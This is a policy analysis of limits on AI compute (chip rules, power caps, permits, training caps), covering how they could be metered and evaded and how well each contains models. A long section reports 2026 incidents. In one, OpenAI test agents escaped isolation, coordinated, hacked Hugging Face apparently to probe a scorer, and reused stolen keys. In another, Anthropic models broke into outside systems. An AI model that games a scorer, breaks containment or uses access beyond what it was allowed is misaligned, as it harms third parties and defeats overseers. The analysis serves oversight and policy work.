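Gundlach and colleagues take the 2.8-fold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. The other two rates are assumptions that show how much the answer changes if progress is faster. Some evidence suggests it might be. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability falls at least ninefold a year, although that includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about 1% of the compute, which implies a faster rate than any in the table. But one pair of models is weak evidence, since xAI may have used its compute wastefully and Moonshot may have trained Kimi on stronger models' answers.

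A developer whose compute is restricted can regain its old level of capability and still be far behind its competitors. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. If that pace continues for one developer while a government cuts its rival's compute to a tenth and holds it there, better algorithms would let the rival train the model it could have trained before the cut after 2.2 years. By then, the unrestricted developer would have about 370 times as much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. That would be a large success for a government trying to stay ahead of a competitor, but a government trying to keep a particular ability from existing would only have delayed it by 2.2 years.

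By the same figures, a worldwide freeze that held training runs at their present size would slow progress to roughly 40% of its former speed but not stop it. Effective compute now doubles about 3.8 times a year, and it would double about 1.5 times a year if only algorithms improved. To stop progress, a government would have to lower the cap by nearly two-thirds every year. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two.

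All of this assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute is scarce, which they may not. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a company that loses nine-tenths of its chips can no longer run most of its experiments. If that halved the rate of improvement, from a yearly gain of 2.8-fold to about 1.7-fold, recovery from a tenfold cut would take 4.5 years instead of 2.2.

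How much this matters depends on who else is under the limit. If the United States restricts only Chinese companies, they can read American papers, study open models and hire people who know the methods, so they need fewer experiments of their own. Under a worldwide cap, companies would have nobody to copy from. The table therefore overstates the speed of recovery most for a global limit and least for a limit on a single country. Nobody knows how large the effect is, because some discoveries need very large experiments and others need only a few chips.

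### Existing thresholds in one unit

The rules described so far set their thresholds in chips, megawatts or operations, which makes them hard to compare. The table puts them on the same scale by estimating how long a site just below each threshold would take to finish a given training run. It uses Epoch AI's conversion of 1.75 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, and assumes that the chips run at half their rated speed.

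| Largest site below the threshold | H100s | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule of November 2026 | 750 | 309 days | 8 years | 85 years |
| 20 MW (S. 4214) | 11,400 | 20 days | 7 months | 5.6 years |
| 50 MW (PJM registry) | 28,600 | 8 days | 81 days | 2.2 years |
| 75 MW (Texas Senate Bill 6) | 42,900 | 5 days | 54 days | 18 months |
| 10²⁰ operations a second (Executive Order 14110) | 100,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |

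Developers may achieve something closer to 40% of rated speed. At that speed, each run would take a quarter longer, and the 750 chips would need 386 days for 10²⁵ operations. Newer chips would finish sooner than H100s on the same power.

Only the chip rule comes close to preventing a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and it applies only to companies with ties to China and a few other countries. A site small enough to fall under the 20-megawatt test's limit could complete such a run every three weeks. The PJM and Texas thresholds were never meant to stop training. Even if a legislature turned them into bans on larger sites, companies could still train models of today's size at smaller ones.

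Limits on the size of a site look more effective in the right-hand column. A developer is unlikely to spend five and a half years on one run, because the model would be obsolete before it was finished. Belfield thought in 2024 that someone could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, on a site drawing 5 gigawatts. A 20-megawatt site would need more than a thousand years to do the same training. Limits on power and building permits could therefore stop developers from scaling up, unless they could link many sites together.

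To stop smaller runs, a government would have to set the power limit far lower than any legislature has proposed. For a run of 10²⁵ operations to take at least a year, a site could have no more than about 630 H100s, which draw 1.1 megawatts. For 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 11 megawatts. A limit of 1.1 megawatts would restrict many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI, unless the government could tell AI chips from ordinary servers.

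A limit set in megawatts also loosens as hardware and algorithms improve. If each year hardware does 1.4 times as much computation per watt and algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 2.8, the same power supports nearly four times as much effective compute after one year and about fifteen times as much after two. A 20-megawatt site could then, after two years, do what takes about 300 megawatts today.

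### The data centres that already exist

Most limits restrict additions to computing capacity, so developers can still use what already exists. One percent of the world's roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres, or 300 megawatts, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. One percent of China's much smaller stock would take about four months.

Under a freeze on new chips, developers could also do larger training runs, because they use most of their chips for other work. A company that now uses a quarter of its research compute for the final run could make that run four times as large by giving up its experiments, and larger still by serving fewer customers. It would lose revenue and its research would slow, but it might accept this if it thought rivals would do the same.

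Chips wear out or become too expensive to run. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the life of AI chips at only a few years. But sales have grown so fast that most chips in use are less than two years old. If chips last five years and production stopped completely, most of those in use would run for at least three more years. Over three years, a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency would multiply what the remaining chips could do by about 22. The best model anyone could train would therefore keep improving for years after production stopped, though much more slowly than with new chips.

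Electricity rules could limit the use of chips that are already installed, but across-the-board cuts would have to be enormous. If governments everywhere cut off 90% of the power to AI data centres, the remaining 3 gigawatts would still be ten times the 300 megawatts in the example above. Hospitals and businesses that depend on AI would lose their service long before the last frontier developer lost the ability to train. A government would have a better chance of stopping training altogether by restricting the use of chips for training and leaving other uses alone.

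### Proposals to cap training itself

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Developers could not deploy unreleased systems. After the pause, companies would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system.

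Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also permanently bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a lower bar than most people mean by superintelligence. The definition is much less clear than the compute threshold, since lawyers could argue about whether some existing systems already meet it.

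The pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also low. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover models that use half as much compute as GPT-4 did. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold ten times higher. Even the lower threshold could miss capable models. If Kimi K2.5 used 1% as much compute as Grok 4, it took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and an American company could train an equally good model without reaching the threshold.

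The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and a cap needs such adjustments to keep up with better algorithms. To hold capability at a fixed level, the secretary would have to lower the threshold by about two-thirds a year. Companies would press to raise it instead, since each reduction would bring more of them under the rule.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. Employees at several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. When it appeared, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.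 Democrats have since won both chambers, but the bill still faces the same obstacles as Sanders' data-centre moratorium.

An American pause would not bind a developer in China or the Gulf. The bill calls for international agreements, and several researchers have sketched possible terms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap called a "Compute Pause Button". They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second as a threshold for examining clusters more closely. Chips would come with limits on how much they could compute, an international registry would record their owners, and governments would control how many the factories made.

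Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a fixed compute ceiling to go out of date. They propose that experts meet regularly to test models on a broad range of abilities. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the experts would lower the ceiling to match. Regulators would use tests to set the limit and compute to enforce it, so they wouldn't have to predict which ability will prove dangerous. But the experts would always be reacting to a model that someone had already trained.

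Countries also need a reason to join, so Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Under it, only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. That would be a strong incentive for most countries but a weak one for China if its own factories catch up. Belfield concedes that his whole scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train across scattered sites.

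The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would also restrict chip sales to countries outside the agreement. Members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, under a presumption of approval that does not extend to chipmaking machines. A chip lasts a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many years.

Inspectors would watch the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. They would also track the extreme ultraviolet machines. The authors think this is feasible because probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Some of these plants also make smartphone chips, but an inspector could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. If monitoring proved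 impossible, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips, which would also prevent everything useful that people might have done with them.

Production controls alone would not affect chips that are already installed. The draft treaty therefore also puts existing chips under monitoring, which is harder to verify than the production controls.

### How inspectors would check, and where checks fail

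Enforcing a cap on operations requires counting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to use hardware for this or related tasks. The EU applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on developers' own figures, and no government has an independent technical method for checking them.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most useful source available now. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres. Software can also sort workloads by their power use and network traffic. Inspectors couldn't distinguish a training run from a large climate simulation by power readings alone. In cooperative tests the software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose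 inspectors screened 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were training runs, and the software was right about 95% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. The inspectors would still have to find out whether any of the runs exceeded the cap. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer that disguises its work.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more precise. An H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them. One alternative spreads about 10,000 tiny security circuits over the chip, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit stops working when its allowance of operations runs out. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it checks everything that goes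 in and out. The case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but breaking into it would defeat the whole system.

Ansari cites an estimate that such metering controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations would by then achieve what takes roughly 300 to 4,000 times as much compute today. Governments that waited for the controls before agreeing on a cap would be capping far stronger systems than today's.

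Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the meters at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart one finished chip in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped *n* altered chips into the supply, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999*ⁿ*

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand at random, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. They would have a 47% chance of detecting 630 altered H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, and would almost certainly detect the 6,300 needed for 10²⁶. Random checks therefore protect a high cap much better than a low one. Inspectors could test one chip in a hundred instead, but testing destroys or delays expensive hardware. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, staff from rival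 countries in each factory, and random allocation of chips to buyers, so that a cheat couldn't know where the altered ones would end up.

None of this would help with chips that left the factory before the agreement. Many millions of chips already lack tamper-proof meters, and a country could quietly set some aside. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these chips and the data centres that hold them, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for hidden stocks. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low one, and with that much uncertainty an inspector can't be sure a declaration is complete. Even the low estimate is hundreds of times the number needed for a yearlong run of 10²⁵ operations.

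For registered chips without meters, Belfield describes a simpler check. An auditor sends a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets. This works well for chips that are supposed to be idle, but a chip that is supposed to be serving customers may miss the deadline because of permitted work.

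### Training spread over many sites

Every threshold based on the size of a site assumes that each model is trained at one site. A developer can instead train copies of a model at several sites, each on different data, and regularly combine the changes. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at 16 bits per parameter sends 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. If the sites did this after every training step, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. The sites can train for longer between exchanges, but the copies then diverge, and the developer usually needs more computation for the same result.

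Two sites just under 20 megawatts could together complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months if these delays did not slow them, or in five months if the delays cut their speed by a third. Spreading the work over two or three sites is therefore an easy way around a site limit. Spreading it over hundreds of sites would be much slower and would need fast connections between all of them, though a government with its own fibre network might manage it.

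The linked-site provisions in the November chip rule and S. 4214 are meant to prevent this, but they work only if someone can tell the sites are linked. Heavy, regular traffic between two data centres is one sign of a link, but cloud companies also move large amounts of ordinary data between their sites.

A cap on operations doesn't depend on where the chips are, but someone still has to count the operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million H100-hours with the chips at half their peak speed. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the customer reaches a set fraction of the threshold. If the warning came at a tenth, a developer could divide the run equally among eleven companies and never set it off. To catch this, the companies would have to share their records with one another or with regulators, including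 those abroad. They would also need to know who each customer was acting for, since the developer could rent through eleven different firms. The software that recognises training is also less accurate when a run is split among several providers.

A cap becomes harder to enforce as it falls. To offset a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 6 × 10²² in five years. A single server with eight H100s could exceed that in less than six months. Inspectors would then have to find machines that fit in a cupboard, of which there are already a great many, rather than buildings that draw as much power as a town. This is why Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may eventually have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. Those are harder to count than chips, and a researcher can carry a breakthrough across a border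 without any hardware.

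## What each limit can do to keep a model contained

Even if every country agreed on a training cap and every developer obeyed it, existing models and the machines that run them would remain. These models can do harm if a thief copies their weights, the developer publishes them, a customer misuses a hosted version, or a model breaks into other organisations' systems while working as an agent, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

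### Stolen weights

Weight security mainly helps before a theft, by keeping copies few and well guarded. A cap on outgoing traffic also gives the developer time to interrupt a theft in progress. If the cap stretches the theft to nine days and an alarm lets the developer stop it after two, the thief has less than a quarter of the file, which is of little use. Permit conditions can help by requiring suitable networks when a company builds the site, but chip and power limits can't stop a file from leaving.

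Chips matter after the theft, because the thief needs hardware to run the model. The weights have to fit into the chips' memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte file needs at least 13 of them, or 7 if the thief compresses it to half the size. Answering many requests quickly takes more, and Sastry and colleagues' estimate for 2024 was a few dozen chips per copy. If each copy needs *h* chips and the thief controls *H*, the number of copies that can run at once is

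*N* = *H* / *h*

With 36 chips per copy, that gives:

| Hardware the thief controls | H100s | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| A small rented cluster | 100 | 2 |
| The threshold in the US chip rule of November 2026 | 750 | 20 |
| A 20-megawatt site | 11,400 | about 320 |
| All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's middle estimate) | 660,000 | about 18,000 |

A limit on inference hardware caps how many copies of a model can run at once, but it doesn't prevent a single copy from running. Someone who stole the weights could run the model very slowly on an ordinary server with enough memory and no AI chips.

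How much it helps to cap the number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on the harm. A terrorist group that wants advice on a weapon needs only one copy for an afternoon. A campaign to hack thousands of companies needs many agents, so a shortage of chips would hinder it. But 20 copies running for a year do as much work as 240 running for a month, so for some purposes the cap only causes a delay. The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair the security holes that the model could exploit.

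The cap is also weakest against states, the most likely thieves. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, 1% of them could run about 550 copies of the model. A criminal gang would have to rent its chips, and a cloud company that checked its customers could refuse to serve it. Ansari rates such identity checks as achievable within a few years. He also mentions infrared imaging, which can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, though picking out one cabinet in an ordinary computer room would be much harder.

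### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as a theft that gives everyone a copy. A shortage of chips still limits what each user can run, but no authority can cut the power to thousands of scattered machines. A permit condition could require a review before publication, but only from developers that need a permit in the country that imposes the condition.

Some control remains when people run a published model on rented machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes safeguards inside a model from those of the platform running it. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside the model, but a cloud company can still check its customers and refuse some of them. People who run the model on their own hardware can avoid both kinds of safeguard.

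Publication also helped the victim of the July attack. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems that month and wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This is one company's experience, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A developer could meet the same need by giving verified defenders special access, but would have to arrange this before the emergency.

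### A customer who misuses a hosted model

Weight security keeps a hosted model on the developer's servers, where the developer can close an offender's account within minutes. It doesn't keep out a customer with a valid account. Cutting chips or power to stop one customer would slow down or disconnect all of them.

Laws based on training compute barely address this failure. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one impose no duties on inference. A customer can often get better results from the same model by paying for many attempts or longer reasoning. He cites the possibility that a developer could use more inference to reach a capability with a hundredth of the training compute. The model could then fall under the threshold and still be dangerous if someone can pay to run it.

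He assesses 20 ways to monitor or control inference and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial use. They work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates and the customer has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because a service receives huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs, and reading those requests intrudes more on privacy. Permit conditions could require a site to verify its customers and keep records, but an offender can still spread the work over several accounts or companies.

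### Models that attack outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work. The agents carried out the attack over the network while the model ran on OpenAI's own machines.

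OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to one of these tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines. By then the attack may have been fading. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out after a security alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its own network, which it linked to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

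OpenAI stopped the tests soon after that alert and blocked outgoing connections on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work using that family of models and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the model responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. Weight security therefore helped contain the model, because it let OpenAI stop its own staff and systems from running it. Neither company's account describes chip limits, power limits or permits as helping to stop the agents.

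The later intrusion into OpenAI's own network shows why stopping one model may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Ending a run doesn't remove passwords an agent has stolen or programs it has already placed on someone else's machine.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

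Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 past runs it reviewed. A random sample of a thousand runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. In one incident, the model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. In another, a public software registry removed the model's harmful package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. In the third, the model recognised that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern, because the newest model behaved best, but warns that three cases without a controlled comparison can't establish one.

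A chip limit would have to be very tight to prevent an attack like the one in July. Suppose each copy of the model runs on 36 chips and serves 50 agents at once, which is a guess. The 700 agents would then need 14 copies, or about 500 H100s drawing 0.9 megawatts. That is below every hardware threshold in the American rules and bills.

A limit on the compute each agent could use on a task might have helped. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. The 22% of the test's tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. A developer can cap the time an agent spends on one task or reward it for giving up on an impossible one, but a regulator can't do either by counting chips or megawatts.

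Permit conditions could require sealed networks and alarms, but they would have to cover the systems where a model acts. OpenAI carries out its agents' actions on isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and the Anthropic incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside partner. Conditions on the building that houses the AI chips might not have covered either system.

The developers have more confidence in monitoring. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its monitors at recognising this behaviour. The outside reviewers didn't check the claim, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their review notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside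 its scope. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### The four failures compared

The table gives the most that each limit could plausibly do, assuming that some authority had the legal power to use it.

| Failure | Chips | Weight security | Power | Permit conditions |
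|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Scarce chips cap the number of copies afterwards. They do nothing before or during the theft. | Strongest before the theft. A traffic cap can turn minutes into days, which leaves time to interrupt it. No use afterwards. | Can stop a copy at a known site within an hour, but one cabinet is very hard to find. | Can require guarded networks before a site opens. No use after a theft. |
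| The developer publishes the weights | Scarce chips limit what each user can run afterwards. | Works only before release. | Can't reach thousands of scattered machines. | Could require a review before release, but only from developers that need a permit. |
| A customer misuses a hosted model | A cut slows every customer, because it can't single out the offender. | Keeps the model where the developer can watch it and close accounts within minutes. Doesn't stop a paying customer. | Stops every customer at the site. | Can require identity checks and records in advance, which also help an investigation. |
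| A model attacks outside systems | Limits the number of agents, but a few hundred may need only a few hundred chips. | Locking the weights stops new runs. OpenAI took four days to do it. Doesn't block an agent's network connections. | Stops the agents at one site within an hour of an order, along with everyone else there. | Can require sealed networks, alarms and a tested way to end a run. |

In the last two rows, the developer has faster and more precise tools than any government, because it can close an account or end a run. A government needs a limit of its own for cases where the developer doesn't notice the problem, doesn't want to act, or has lost control of its systems.

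### The pauses and who else could have ordered them

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some research was slowly resuming under new controls. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays.

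Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training, but that summary is AI-generated and so is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own account.

The developer's own decision was the binding constraint on the paused work, so more power or chips would not have restarted it. The developer can reverse that decision whenever it likes, which is the main reason to ask whether someone else could have imposed the pause.

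None of the four limits gives an American authority a ready way to keep a model contained. Export rules do little to control chips already in use in the United States, grid operators are allowed to act only to protect the grid, permits mostly govern new sites, and no federal licence covers closed weights that stay in the country.

LawAI considers the Defense Production Act the most promising existing power. This Korean War law lets the president direct industry for national defence, so in theory the government could use it to order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use and thinks it unlikely, because no president has used the relevant power to allocate resources since the Cold War. The Act was also due to expire in September 2025, so an order today would depend on Congress having renewed it.

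Another part of the Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they make a voluntary agreement that the president approves. LawAI suggests that this could cover a joint pause in training, which would ease a developer's fear that its rivals will carry on. But each company would still have to agree. The shutdown orders in the Sanders and Casar bill would go further and apply to the model directly, so the new department wouldn't need to control the developer's chips or electricity.

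An authority also has to know whom to order. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the company didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after it had begun to stop the tests itself. An outside order would have achieved more on 27 June, if the law had required OpenAI to report that day's alert and an official had taken it more seriously than the staff on call did. The Defense Production Act gives the government broad power to demand information, and President Biden used it as the basis for his reporting rules on frontier models.

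An authority could also have decided when training restarted. The reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted them to the events of 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months and should examine whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A permit condition or a new law could keep the relevant work on hold until such an inquiry ended. Without such a rule, the company decides how long the pause lasts and what outsiders may examine.

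### Shutting down a whole site

Cutting the power is the bluntest way to stop a model. Data centres already have breakers and emergency switches, mainly for fires and electrical faults, and some grid operators can disconnect a large site remotely.

Even the 50 minutes that a one-gigawatt site would need under SPP's normal limit would have been fast enough in July if anyone had known about the attack. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. But OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants monitoring systems to shut down the worst cases without waiting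 for a person.

A power cut also stops far more than it needs to. If the July agents drew 0.9 megawatts on a 500-megawatt campus, they would use about 0.2% of its electricity. Ending the test in software would cost almost nothing, while a day without power would cost the campus about $33 million in lost business, by the Carnegie Endowment researchers' revenue estimate. That figure doesn't include the harm to hospitals and other customers.

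The case for a physical switch is that software controls can fail. On 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and someone with that access may be able to interfere with the tools operators use to stop a program. An agent can't reconnect a breaker that a person has opened by hand. Staff would also have to stop the backup generators and keep the machines from restarting the same jobs when the power returned.

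Shutting down a data centre doesn't stop a model that also runs elsewhere. Developers often serve a popular model from several data centres, so closing one may only send its traffic to the others. An authority could order the developer to stop at every site, but if someone has stolen a copy, investigators must first find the machine running it. If that machine is abroad, they also need another government's help.

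### Does a slower build-out buy time for security?

Those who want to slow the build-out argue that security needs time to catch up with the models. Suppose strong enough security will take two years to develop, and a model that can defeat today's security will arrive in one. By the estimates used earlier, a worldwide freeze on the size of training runs would slow progress to about 40% of its former speed. The model would then arrive in two and a half years, six months after the security was ready instead of a year before.

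A slower build-out does little to contain existing models. OpenAI's research model had escaped its test environment on machines that were already running. A freeze on building permits in July would have started to affect computing capacity about two years later.

Even for future models, the extra time helps only if developers spend it on security. OpenAI's pause did this by moving people from other work to security. A chip shortage might instead take resources away from security, because monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI says it is devoting significantly more computing power to monitoring, and a company with too few chips would have to choose between monitoring its agents and serving its customers.

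How a government slows the build-out also affects containment. A limit on the size of each site could push a developer to replace one 500-megawatt campus with 25 sites of 20 megawatts. If each site held the weights and had a 1% yearly risk of a leak, the yearly risk of a leak from at least one site would be 22%. A national freeze could also let foreign developers catch up and publish models as capable as the ones American companies were guarding, although foreign developers that train on American models' answers would slow down too.

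A government could avoid some of these problems by tying the delay to security instead of setting a fixed period. OpenAI did something similar when it held back its largest run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. An authority could let a developer switch on its next data hall only after outside testers had tried and failed to get an agent out of the existing one.
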